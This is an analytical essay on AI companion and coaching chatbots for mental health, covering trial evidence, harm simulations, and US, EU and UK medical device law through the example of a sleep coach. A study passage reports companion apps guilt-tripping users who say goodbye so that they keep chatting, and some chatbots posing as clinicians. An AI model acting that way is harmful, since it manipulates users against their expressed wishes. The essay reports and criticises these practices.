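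*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a randomised trial that complicates the claim that AI companions are addictive. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games, and four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Volunteers given a companion by a researcher may take to it less than people who seek one out. Still, the trial is a useful reminder that using something daily does not make it harmful.

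### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Some chatbots try to stop people leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in very long conversations. A goodbye gives the app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

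The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had another AI model, GPT-4o, play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for going or offering to show them a selfie first. Five of the six apps used such tactics and one did not, so the tactics appear to be a choice rather than an unavoidable result of the technology.

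In experiments with 3,300 US adults, chatbots' manipulative replies to a goodbye increased users' subsequent activity in the chat by up to 14 times. The multiple may make the effect sound larger than it is, because people usually do very little after saying goodbye. Participants stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so such replies may not even benefit the company in the long run.

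De Freitas and colleagues show a chatbot working against a wish that the user has just expressed. They measured engagement, though, and a few more minutes of chat is not an injury to anyone's mental health. The chatbot's behaviour is much easier to test for than the sleep coach's, because an inspector can say goodbye to an app a thousand times before it goes on sale and read the replies.

### Simulations built from real cases

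Researchers have used simulation to study more severe harm, because experiments on people would be unethical. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They used GPT-5 to rewrite each case for people of different ages, sexes and incomes, which produced 2,160 scenarios. For each scenario, GPT-5 also wrote a series of user messages that grew more disturbed, following a clinical model of how the condition develops. In one addiction scenario, a young child first chats about her puppy, then calls the chatbot her secret best friend, and is eventually late for ballet because she would rather talk to it.

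The researchers sent these messages to four models and used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to grade each reply. It judged that 37% of the replies made further harm more likely and 53% made it less likely. GPT-5 gave a helpful reply 87% of the time on average, compared with 26% for Euryale, a hobbyist-adapted model that many people use for companionship and role-play. Addiction was among the conditions the models handled worst. Excluding neutral replies, 55% of the four models' replies about addiction were harmful, compared with 23% for depression. The models also did worse with early signs than with most later stages. GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76% in the first stage to 93% in the fourth, which suggests that models recognise an open crisis more easily than a gradual decline towards one.

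The design limits what the study can show about behaviour over time. GPT-5 had written the user's messages in advance, so the simulated person deteriorated whatever the chatbot replied. The grader saw a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation. The researchers left the conversation out so that each reply would be judged independently, but this also hid any harm that comes from repetition. The study is therefore a large test of single replies in worsening situations. GPT-5-mini may also have scored the larger model in its family too generously, and all four models ran without the instructions that a company would normally add to its product.

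### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can also help people. In the best-known trial, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a generative chatbot, in 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, more than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours refining it. *The Digital Mirror* reports that the trial had 210 participants. They had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. People who used Therabot for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list, and the difference in eating-disorder symptoms remained at the eight-week follow-up. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that participants in the eating-disorder group did not yet have an eating disorder, so the result bears more on prevention than on treatment.

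The main weakness of the Therabot trial is its waiting-list control. People on a waiting list know they are receiving nothing, whereas those with the chatbot get attention and expect to improve. In the Motivista trial, patients using the control app improved more than half as much as those using the real one. Therabot's advantage would probably shrink against a control app, though it might not disappear. Specialists also spent years of combined labour refining Therabot, so a company that builds a coach on a general model in a few weeks cannot use the result as evidence for its own product.

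Older chatbots have a longer record. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved on depression by about 0.44 standard deviations more than students who only received information, but anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. The benefit is therefore less certain for anxiety, the problem the sleep coach's user has.

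In 2026 Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested something much closer to a coaching tool. For two weeks, 125 adults with at least mild symptoms used a chatbot from the company Spring Health, and their depression and anxiety each fell by about 0.32 standard deviations. The researchers work for the company and had no control group, and they rightly call the result exploratory. People who volunteer when they feel bad often feel better two weeks later anyway, and those with the worst symptoms have the most room to improve, which may partly explain why the chatbot seemed to help them most. An automatic monitor flagged ten participants, none of whom needed an urgent call. It screened for self-harm and harm to or from other people, so it could not have detected growing reliance on the chatbot.

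A better comparison would show what a therapeutic chatbot adds to an ordinary one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigning 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only filled in questionnaires. This was a pilot study with about 60 people in each group, and a larger version would be worthwhile.

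Benefit and harm may both be real, even in the same product. The trials of Therabot and the Spring Health chatbot lasted two to four weeks, whereas in those of Morrin and colleagues' reports that gave a length of use, people had typically used their chatbot for a year. A chatbot coach could ease someone's insomnia within weeks and, months later, be keeping her from her friends.

### Cause, dose and vulnerable groups

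How much proof regulators need depends on what they want to do. To ban guilt-tripping at the end of a chat, they may only need evidence that it keeps people talking after they have said they want to leave, and the farewell experiments come close to showing that. They would need more to conclude that a chatbot made a particular man delusional, because they would have to know whether he would have become delusional without it, and none of these studies can show that.

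The evidence on time spent does not support any particular daily limit in minutes. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user about 28. The raters found intensive use, meaning most waking hours or repeated sessions of eight hours or more, in only 42 of the 185 harm reports, though some people may not have mentioned it. Minutes may also be the wrong unit. If the sleep coach's user spends half a minute on each of her forty questions, she uses the app for 20 minutes a day, and a half-hour limit would never stop her.

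Protecting only people with a diagnosis would probably miss many of those at risk. Nearly half of the first-hand harm reports (43 of 95) record no psychiatric diagnosis. The share with a diagnosis is lower across all 185 reports, but the form for relatives and friends did not ask about previous diagnoses. Fang and colleagues found more dependence among people who had used companion chatbots before, and more loneliness among those who attach strongly to others, but they had not planned these analyses as tests of cause. The evidence has a larger gap on children, since only 13 of the 185 reports concerned someone known to be under 18 and most of the experiments recruited adults.

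Trials of benefit often exclude the people regulators worry about most. Graupensperger and colleagues excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, serious mental illness or a current therapist. This was a sensible precaution for an early product, but regulators cannot tell from a good result how the chatbot would treat such people in an app store, where nobody screens them out.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that applies here. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI.

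Companies could shorten the wait by running their own trials. The maker of the sleep coach could randomly give half its new users a version that offers support instead of repeated reassurance, then compare the two groups' anxiety and contact with friends after eight weeks. OpenAI made a roughly similar comparison when it tested ChatGPT with and without "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risk that becomes clear only over time. It found that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats. But that work so far covers only self-harm and harm to others, and the sleep coach's user would very likely prefer the version that keeps answering her.

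## Intended use: how the law decides what a chatbot is for

Whether a chatbot is legally a medical device depends on what it is for, not on evidence that it harms people. To determine what a product is for, officials and courts in the United States may consider almost anything that reveals the seller's purpose, including how customers use the product, while those in the European Union and the United Kingdom rely mainly on what the manufacturer has written about it.

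### How American law infers a purpose

Section 201(h) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the FDA set out for its advisers in 2025, mainly defines a device as a product intended either for a purpose connected with disease or to affect the body's structure or functions. The second category is very broad. Sleep is a bodily function, so a chatbot sold to improve sleep might qualify even if nobody mentioned insomnia. The exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software keeps many such products out of the definition.

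The federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4 sets out how to establish what a seller intends a product to be used for. Its current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, under *Meaning of intended uses*. The test is the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from what they or their representatives say and write, how they designed or composed the product, and the circumstances in which they distribute it. Judges in criminal cases have told juries to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information, so a founder's private intentions count for less than the product's advertisements.

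Claims need not be explicit. In explaining its latest amendment to the regulation, the FDA (2021) gave the example of a device marketed as "CardioCalm", a name that implies a use on the heart. When it proposed the amendment, the agency cited a federal court's view that a seller who only hints that a product treats an illness, "with a wink and a nudge", has still claimed that it does.

The FDA's examples of how design can bear on intended use include a stent sized for a use other than the one its maker states. The agency also discussed software with a locked function, which the maker must not unlock until it has obtained whatever authorisation that function requires. The nearest equivalent in a coaching tool might be a hidden module that scores a depression questionnaire.

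Circumstances can establish a product's intended use even when the seller says nothing about it. When people sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert, the court thought the lack of any label might strengthen the evidence that they were selling a drug, because buyers knew all they needed to from the setting. In another case, a manufacturer denied that it intended its surgeons' gloves for medical procedures, but its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use. The court found the evidence that the gloves were devices overwhelming. Both cases appear in *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), the official publication of the amendment in the Federal Register.

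Some companies argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. The FDA disagreed, noting that Congress wrote "intended" in the statute, not "claimed", and that a 1976 House report expressly allows officials to consider how people use a product. Lower courts have mostly agreed with the agency. The Supreme Court did not decide the question in a 2000 tobacco case, although four dissenting justices sided with the FDA. A chatbot company could therefore still contest the agency's position.

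The precedents also fit chatbots imperfectly, because most concern a substance or an instrument with a known physical effect, such as a steroid sold as a supplement. The FDA accepts that claims may matter more when a product has no such effect. It gives the example of honey, which legally became a drug because the seller called it a cure for various diseases. A chatbot has no active ingredient, and the same language model will discuss recipes as readily as panic attacks, so its design is little evidence of its purpose unless the company adds something specifically clinical.

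The regulation also doesn't make clear how to treat a chatbot's own messages. If a coaching chatbot tells a user that it can treat her anxiety, a court might treat the claim as a statement by the seller's representative or merely as an unpredictable output. The FDA's definition of a firm includes its representatives, "both individuals and corporate entities", and a chatbot is neither. But the seller wrote the instructions that the chatbot follows, so a court could still treat repeated claims of this kind as evidence that the seller designed it to make them.

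A product's purpose can change as it passes from one company to another. Under the regulation, a seller who intends a different use from the previous owner's must supply labelling for that new use. By the same logic, a start-up that builds a depression treatment on a general language model gives its own app a medical purpose without giving one to the developer's model.

### What a company's knowledge proves

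Companies often know that their products are used in ways they never advertised. Doctors, for instance, regularly use authorised devices for unapproved purposes when they think a patient will benefit. Until 2021 the regulation required a manufacturer that knew of such a use to provide adequate labelling for it, which seemed to mean that knowing about a use was enough to make it a new intended use.

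The FDA spent six years revising this provision. It published a replacement in January 2017 that referred to the "totality of the evidence", and industry groups petitioned against it. The agency postponed the change, making the delay indefinite in March 2018, and started again. The final version, which took effect on September 1, 2021, removed the old sentence and specified that a firm is not considered to intend a new use solely because it knows that health care providers prescribe or use its device for that purpose.

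That protection applies only if the device already has FDA authorisation or is exempt from premarket notification. The users must also be health care providers, whom the Federal Register text defines as people such as physicians, nurses and pharmacists with state permission to prescribe or use medical products in their work. Because of the word "solely", the firm's knowledge can still count alongside other evidence.

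This does not help the maker of a consumer chatbot. In a footnote, the FDA states that its position on knowledge does not extend to products that are not yet lawfully marketed for any medical use, and its definitions place products sold for non-medical purposes in that group. The person confiding in the chatbot is also not a health care provider.

Under the regulation, a seller's intent "may" be shown by circumstances in which people use the product, with the seller's knowledge, for a purpose for which it is neither labelled nor advertised. Knowledge alone therefore does not necessarily make such a chatbot a device, and how much weight it deserves depends on the facts. One commenter wanted the FDA to consider unapproved use only where it was widespread and mainly due to promotion. The agency declined, but didn't propose a threshold of its own. In its view, a single piece of evidence may be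 enough in some cases, while others need several.

The amendment therefore leaves open what happens when consumers use a chatbot as a therapist. The FDA could point to the laughing gas case, in which the court accepted that buyers' intentions can be relevant as evidence of the seller's. Chatbot companies also know a good deal about their users, and some publish estimates of how many discuss their mental health. But the gloves had a single customer with a single use, whereas the analysis that Bernaerts and colleagues cite found personal matters in only a small share of ChatGPT conversations. A company that sells a product for many purposes does not obviously intend each of them in the legal sense. A coaching tool is more exposed to regulation, because a larger share of its users probably arrive with a problem that a clinician might treat.

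### What disclaimers do

Courts have repeatedly disregarded disclaimers that other evidence contradicts. One seller labelled imitation cocaine as incense and "not for drug use". A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana marked "not for human consumption", though its staff knew customers bought it to consume. A website offered steroids and the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis "for research only". In all three cases the courts treated the products as drugs. The judge in the website case told the jury it was not bound by the seller's statements if other evidence conflicted with them.

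Changing only the wording may not help a company. In a letter to one importer, the FDA relied partly on the firm's removal of references to a psychoactive component from its website. If a coaching company replaced "therapy" with "support" but kept the same programme for panic disorder, the edits might count against it.

If the company advertises, designs and distributes its coach as a sleep aid, an honest notice that the coach does not treat illness still makes a medical purpose harder to prove, because it is consistent with the other evidence. But the notice would not protect a user who reads it, believes it and asks about her heart anyway, so a company can meet a test of purpose with wording more easily than a test of safety.

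### The European and British tests

Article 2(1) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. Under Article 2(12), the intended purpose comes from what the manufacturer says on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material or sales statements, and in its clinical evaluation, not from how customers use the software. Recital 19, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, excludes software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing, and general-purpose software even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

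Under the older device rules, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Brain Products* (2012) that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. BioSemi sold a system for recording the brain's electrical activity and stated that it was not for medical use. A competitor had argued that BioSemi needed to certify the system as a device.

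*Snitem* (2017) concerned software that helped doctors prescribe by checking a patient's data for drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The court held that this function made the software a medical device, even though it never acted on anyone's body. It distinguished such software from programs that only store or transmit data. A chatbot that only produces words can therefore be a medical device if its maker intends those words to serve a medical purpose.

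The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) explains how developers should apply these rules. The group is made up of EU member state representatives, and its guidance is not legally binding. The European Commission announced a revised version on June 17, 2025 (*Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025). Sobande (2025), writing for a regulatory consultancy, found clarifications but no substantive changes. One clarification is that each module of a larger product needs its own clearly defined purpose, so a company cannot rely on a general description of its app to cover a symptom checker inside it.

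OpenRegulatory, another consultancy, concludes in its guide *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) that a product's status depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, and hardly at all on how it works. The Austrian law firm DORDA reports in *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* that the Commission has also proposed amendments to clarify how the regulation classifies software.

In Britain, too, the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material determine a product's intended purpose. *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification*, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published in February 2025 and revised in July, requires developers to consider whether a product has "sufficient functionality" as well as a medical purpose. The functionality test resembles the distinction in *Snitem* between software that analyses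 data and software that stores it. A generative chatbot would probably pass this test easily because it composes a new reply for every user, so the dispute would be about its purpose.

Purpose can be hard to determine even when the manufacturer chooses every word. The EU device lawyer Erik Vollebregt, in Medtech Insight's *Therapy Chatbots And Medtech Laws*, calls the border between lifestyle advice and treatment "pretty fuzzy" and advises companies to think hard about what they claim. Vollebregt also warns them to make sure users cannot get the chatbot to give treatment advice. Makers of ordinary wellness products, such as meditation recordings, do not have this problem because the content is the same for every user.

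### How design choices change the answer

In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) examined this border one design choice at a time, using the example of a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke. Two design researchers drew up ten questions that a developer would face, listed alternative answers and assessed how EU law would treat each. Four legal scholars reviewed the results over three rounds, until everyone agreed. The results are informed opinion, and the team cautions that regulators may disagree with them and that other illnesses carry other risks.

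The same advice can have different legal consequences depending on who it is for and what it is meant to do. A chatbot's advice to the general public that a daily walk improves wellbeing would normally fall outside device law, but the same advice may count as therapy if a company offers it to stroke survivors as a way to recover movement.

Marsfeldt and colleagues distinguish four roles for a chatbot: an assistant that retrieves facts, an educator that explains them, a coach that encourages healthy behaviour and a clinical expert that interprets a person's own condition. The closer a chatbot's role is to that of the clinical expert, the more likely the chatbot is to be a device. Regulators would normally judge a chatbot with several intended roles by the one with the highest risk. The table applies some of their distinctions to a sleep coach.

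| Design choice | Probably not a device | More likely to be a device |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Anyone who sleeps badly | Patients whose hospital includes the coach in their follow-up care |
| Role | Explains how stress disturbs sleep | Judges whether a user's palpitations are a sign of disease |
| Personal details | Does not use a diagnosis that the user mentions | Adapts its exercises to that diagnosis |
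| Unprompted advice | Sends everyone the same bedtime tip | Predicts that a user's anxiety will worsen and advises her |
| Signs of crisis | Shows the number of a helpline | Alerts a clinician automatically |

A chatbot that qualifies as a device because its replies guide diagnosis or treatment normally belongs in at least class IIa, even if a clinician checks its work, so it needs a notified body's review. A chatbot that conducts crisis counselling by itself could fall in class III, the highest class, if an error might cause death. These requirements are demanding, but Prof. Valmed, which retrieves its answers from a controlled set of documents, became the first chatbot certified in class IIb for supporting decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

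According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, a chatbot's warmth, personality and human manner generally do not affect whether it is a medical device, unless they signal medical authority. Regulators mainly consider what a chatbot is meant to do rather than how it communicates. That priority is sensible for harm through advice, but nearly backwards for harm through behaviour, because much of the danger lies in how the chatbot agrees, soothes and stays available.

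The row on crises also suggests that companies have a legal reason to prefer showing a helpline number, even where alerting a clinician would protect the user better. A company that ignores a user's suicidal thoughts risks liability for neglecting a foreseeable harm, but one that adds automatic alerts to clinicians may turn a wellness product into a device, probably in class IIb. Showing a helpline number avoids both problems in many cases. Alerts also have drawbacks, since some people may hide suicidal thoughts if they know that the chatbot will report them.

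### Is a chatbot that acts like a therapist a medical device?

In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue that language models with therapy-like functions should come under medical device law. According to a press release from their university, TU Dresden (*Researchers call for clear regulations on AI tools*, 2025), some unapproved chatbots give therapy-like guidance or even impersonate licensed clinicians.

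As a claim about what the law already requires, rather than what it should require, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some chatbots do what therapists do.
2. Doing what therapists do serves a medical purpose.
3. What a product does can establish its intended purpose, whatever the maker calls it.
4. A product with a medical purpose is a medical device and must meet the requirements for one.

Critics reject the premise that chatbots do what therapists do because, they say, it misunderstands the nature of therapy. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) compares mental health chatbots to educational tools, because their advice involves no clinical relationship or personal diagnosis. *Waiting for a digital therapist*, a 2023 article on AI psychotherapy, notes that most authors regard therapy as primarily a relationship between people, and suggests that the chatbots of the time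 were probably not even agents. But it treats the missing human relationship as a challenge for developers rather than a final obstacle.

Device law, however, does not require a therapeutic relationship. The FDA cleared Rejoyn as a treatment for symptoms of depression, though nobody considers the app a therapist in the full sense. The comparison with educational tools is much more apt for a chatbot that explains what insomnia is than for one that remembers a user's fears and works through them with her every night.

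The premise that therapy-like help serves a medical purpose is more doubtful, because friends, priests and life coaches also listen to people in distress and suggest ways to cope, and much of that distress isn't an illness. Notsu and colleagues' models did what a kind neighbour would do when they acknowledged the feelings of people with everyday troubles. Ostermann and colleagues could reply by narrowing the claim to chatbots that address a psychiatric condition or offer recognised treatments, such as exposure therapy for panic. The narrower claim is much more persuasive, but it leaves out many coaching tools and most companion chatbots.

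Most of the legal disagreement is about whether what a product does can establish its intended purpose. Under Article 2(12) of the EU Medical Device Regulation, the information the manufacturer supplies defines that purpose, and *Brain Products* confirms that being usable in medicine is not enough to make a product a medical device. A general assistant can act as a therapist when a user asks it to, but it can play many other roles too, so its developer might reasonably say they did not intend it for therapy.

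Marsfeldt and colleagues give the duck argument some support even in the EU. They assess a chatbot's role by its functions and outputs instead of its branding, so an "AI doctor" that only provides general information may be an educator, and a modestly named app may be a clinical expert. An occasional reply outside a product's stated purpose would not change its status, but repeated ones could lead a regulator to reassess it. The argument's premise is stronger in the United States, where the regulation expressly lists design as evidence of intended use. Still, both systems also consider what the maker intended, so function alone does not settle the matter.

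The final premise is nearly true by definition, apart from statutory exclusions such as the one for healthy-lifestyle software. Objections to it usually concern the consequences. The Reason article argues that the FDA should not make helpful chatbots more expensive or complicated to obtain, and cites reports of users who feel more hopeful. This is a fair policy argument that might persuade Congress to change the definition, but it does not affect whether a product meets the current one.

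Ostermann and colleagues also recommend that language models without approval state plainly that they are not approved mental health tools, avoid posing as therapists, keep to basic non-medical information, and recognise when users need professional help and direct them to it. These limits would stop some alarming practices. In a survey that Marsfeldt and colleagues cite, 59% of 1,055 customised health chatbots presented themselves as medical experts, and none had approval from the EU, American or Australian authorities as of September 2024. But a coaching tool could follow every recommendation and still be available all night, agree too readily and replace all of its user's conversations with other people.

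### The sleep coach under each test

The company offers its coach for sleep and stress and does not claim to treat any illness. On those facts alone, the coach probably has no medical purpose in any of the three systems. But advertising relief from panic attacks would be strong evidence of a medical purpose in all three. In the United States, supplying the coach mainly to anxiety clinics might also be strong evidence, even if the company made no medical claims.

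The user's question complicates matters because it asks whether a symptom, her palpitations, is harmless. Marsfeldt and colleagues use a similar example, in which a chatbot that explains the common symptoms of a stroke is an educator, while one that tells a user whether her own symptoms indicate a stroke takes the role of a clinician. The coach's reply falls somewhere between the two. It gives general information about palpitations under stress, but in answer to what she feels that night, and it suggests when to see a doctor. Encouraging someone to consult a clinician does not by itself create a medical purpose, but systematically assessing her symptoms and recommending what to do about them might.

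A European or British regulator would probably overlook one such reply in an app about sleep. Forty a day look more like a regular function, and the regulator could reasonably ask whether the company's description of the coach is still accurate. The repetition then matters legally only as evidence that the coach has taken on a clinical role, not because it harms her.

The company could remove this evidence by instructing the coach not to discuss symptoms. When the user asked about her heart, the coach would say that it can't judge her health, that it understands how frightening this feels, and that they can breathe slowly together. That answer is legally safer and perhaps less reassuring, but if it calms her within seconds, she may still come back forty times a day, and nothing in the coach's conduct would suggest a medical purpose.

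American officials could also consider what the company knows. Its records show how often she asks, and the protection in the 2021 amendment does not apply to the company. But officials would be looking for knowledge that people use the product for a medical purpose, and one anxious user is weak evidence of that. The FDA would have a much better case if internal reports showed that thousands of people relied on the coach to decide whether their chest symptoms were dangerous, and the company kept selling it to them.

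### When nobody intends the harm

When a product's medical purpose brings it under device review, that review can also cover unintended harm. The makers of a treatment for depression do not intend it to make patients worse, but the FDA lists the possibility that patients "become more symptomatic" among the challenges of generative mental health devices. A coaching tool with the same side effects but no medical purpose does not undergo this review.

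Marsfeldt and colleagues illustrate the purpose test with wooden sticks. A stick that holds an ice lolly is a food accessory, while an identical one that a doctor uses to hold down a patient's tongue is a medical device. Either could leave a splinter, but regulating them differently is tolerable because the risk is small and other safety laws cover food. It is harder to defend regulating two copies of the same chatbot differently because one is sold to treat insomnia and the other to improve sleep. If both made their users more anxious, only the maker of the insomnia chatbot might have to report it to the FDA.

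The FDA's authority over a product depends on the product's purpose, even when people have died from using it. In a case the agency cites, a man imported dextromethorphan, an ingredient of some cough medicines, and sold it for recreational use. Five customers died within four months. The appeals court stressed that he knew of the danger when it upheld his 77-month prison sentence, but the FDA had authority because he sold the substance as a drug. A company that knew its companion chatbot was isolating its users would know of a harm, which is different from knowing of a medical use.

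The statute's other route covers products intended to affect a function of the body, and one could argue that it reaches some behavioural harm. A company that designs a chatbot to keep people attached intends to affect how they feel and act, which depends on the brain. The farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would be good evidence of such a design. But this reading might also make slot machines and sad films devices, so a court would probably look for a narrower one. The argument would also not cover the sleep coach, whose maker never intended anyone to depend on it.

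There are good reasons to keep purpose, rather than harm, as the test for a device. Sellers know what they are offering and can find out before launch which rules apply, whereas a side effect may take years to appear. Almost anything people care about can damage somebody's mental health, including social media, exams and romantic relationships, so a test based on the capacity to do harm would give the FDA authority over a large part of ordinary life. The purpose test limits the agency to medicine but leaves unintended harm from other products to other laws.

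A more avoidable problem is that the test can discourage companies from dealing with harm they discover. The maker of the sleep coach would have to detect its anxious user's repeated questions before the chatbot could offer her support instead of reassurance. The company might also track users' anxiety to check that the change worked. Recognising a symptom of health anxiety, adapting the chatbot's response to it and measuring the result look much like treating the condition, so the company would be safer from device law if it never checked for the symptom.

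When a drug company gives health care providers extra safety warnings to reduce the risks of an unapproved use, the FDA does not treat those warnings as evidence that the company intends the use. The agency could take the same approach to features whose only aim is to stop a chatbot from making its users worse. This would at least let the sleep coach's maker count the questions. The FDA would have to draw the line carefully, though, because a company might describe an entire programme of anxiety treatment as a safety feature.

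## The wellness exemption, step by step

The maker of a sleep or stress chatbot can avoid American medical device regulation in two ways. Congress has excluded some healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a device, and the FDA has a policy of not enforcing device requirements against low-risk wellness products, even if they meet that definition. People tend to call both "the wellness exemption", but they cover different products, and only the FDA's policy requires the product to be low-risk.

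### The exclusion and the policy

Congress created the exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and it is now section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers software functions that the seller intends "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and that are unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The FDA ordinarily cannot apply device rules to such software, even if it harms people.

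The policy comes from the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance the agency reissued on January 6 of that year. The FDA does not intend to examine a low-risk wellness product to determine whether it is a device. If it is one, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements, including adverse event reporting. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA could replace it without asking Congress. The agency also warns that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

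Software with claims only about matters such as stress or sleep is not a device, according to the FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies* (2019). If the maker links a healthy lifestyle to a particular disease, even in cautious terms, this exclusion no longer applies and the maker has to rely on the FDA's general wellness policy instead.

Congress wrote the exclusion for software functions rather than whole products. If the sleep coach's maker added a treatment programme for chronic insomnia, the FDA could regulate the programme as a device and consider how the ordinary chat affects it, but could not regulate the chat itself. That division works for an app with separate screens but is much harder to apply to a chatbot, where the same model might give a bedtime tip in one sentence and start a treatment exercise in the next.

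### If wellness software proves dangerous

In section 520(o)(3), which Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* calls the "claw back" provision, Congress let the FDA bring excluded software back under device law if its use would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The FDA must first publish its evidence and a proposed order, and give the public at least 30 days to comment.

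This power does not extend to wellness software. Congress limited it to the functions in subparagraphs (C), (D) and (E), which are electronic patient records, programs that store or display test results, and software that helps health professionals make decisions. Healthy-lifestyle software is in subparagraph (B). A footnote in the FDA's 2019 guidance described the power as covering subparagraphs (A) to (D), which would include wellness software, but an agency can't extend a statute by footnote. The wording may have been a slip, since that guidance dealt only with those four exclusions. If good evidence emerged that sleep-coaching software was making thousands of people more anxious, the FDA could not use this procedure against it.

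The FDA might have another route. Under section 520(o)(4)(C), the exclusions do not limit its authority over software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sets two criteria. There must be too little information to conclude that the rules for the lower classes would make the product reasonably safe and effective, and the product must either have an important role in supporting life or protecting health, or present "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury". The FDA could make a plausible case because there is so little evidence on what months of chatbot use do to anxious people. A potential risk should also be easier to show than a serious harm that is reasonably likely.

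But the criteria describe "a device", so a company would argue that software Congress has excluded can never meet them. The FDA read the provision the opposite way in 2019, saying that excluded software becomes a device again if it meets the class III criteria. The agency would presumably still have to show that the software meets the general definition of a device, perhaps by arguing that the maker intends it to affect sleep, a function of the body.

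Class III devices also require premarket approval. If the FDA concluded that milder rules were enough, the software would no longer meet the class III criteria and, on a literal reading, would again fall outside device law. The agency could therefore impose heavy requirements on the sleep coach's maker or none, with no obvious way to impose something in between.

The FDA can at least study the excluded software. In December 2024 it published a report on the risks and benefits of all five kinds, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reports that the agency has asked the public for input on their safety.

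### The sleep coach and the FDA's questions

The FDA's guidance ends with three questions, A1 to A3, for companies that want to know whether the wellness policy covers their product.

A product passes A1 if the company makes only general claims about it, with no reference to any disease. The permitted subjects are weight, fitness, relaxation or stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep and sexual function. The sleep coach passes because its maker advertises help with sleep and stress, so it can skip A2 and go to the risk test in A3. It would fail A1 if its maker claimed that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder".

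A2 is for companies that do mention a disease. Experts must generally accept that healthy habits matter for that disease, and the company must say that its product either "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. The FDA's examples include software that coaches breathing and relaxation for people with migraine, and an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise for people with anxiety. The sleep coach's maker could probably borrow from both to write an acceptable claim about anxiety.

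The same chatbot can therefore have three different legal positions, depending on one line of advertising:

| What the company advertises | Statutory exclusion | Wellness policy |
|---|---|---|
| Helps you relax and sleep better | Applies | Applies if the product is low risk |
| Coaches relaxation which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety | Does not apply | Applies if the product is low risk |
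| Helps treat your anxiety disorder | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The table is based on the advertised purpose alone. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a product's design and distribution can still show a medical purpose that the company never advertised.

### Can a conversation fail the risk test?

A product fails the risk test if it is invasive, is implanted, or involves a technology that may endanger people when "specific regulatory controls are not applied". The FDA gives the risks from lasers and radiation as examples. The sleep coach is neither invasive nor implanted, so the only open question is whether its technology poses such a risk.

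There is a reasonable argument that talk can fail the low-risk test. The FDA introduces lasers and radiation with "such as", so these are only examples. In the main text of the guidance, the agency asks about "an intervention or technology", while A3 has only "a technology". The FDA tells companies to read the questions in light of the full text, so the wider wording probably governs, and psychological techniques are commonly called interventions. One of the FDA's examples of a product that isn't low risk draws blood from a vein. Nurses routinely do this safely, but it can spread infection if nobody controls how it is done. Reassurance is also usually harmless, but it can harm an anxious person when nothing limits how often she gets it.

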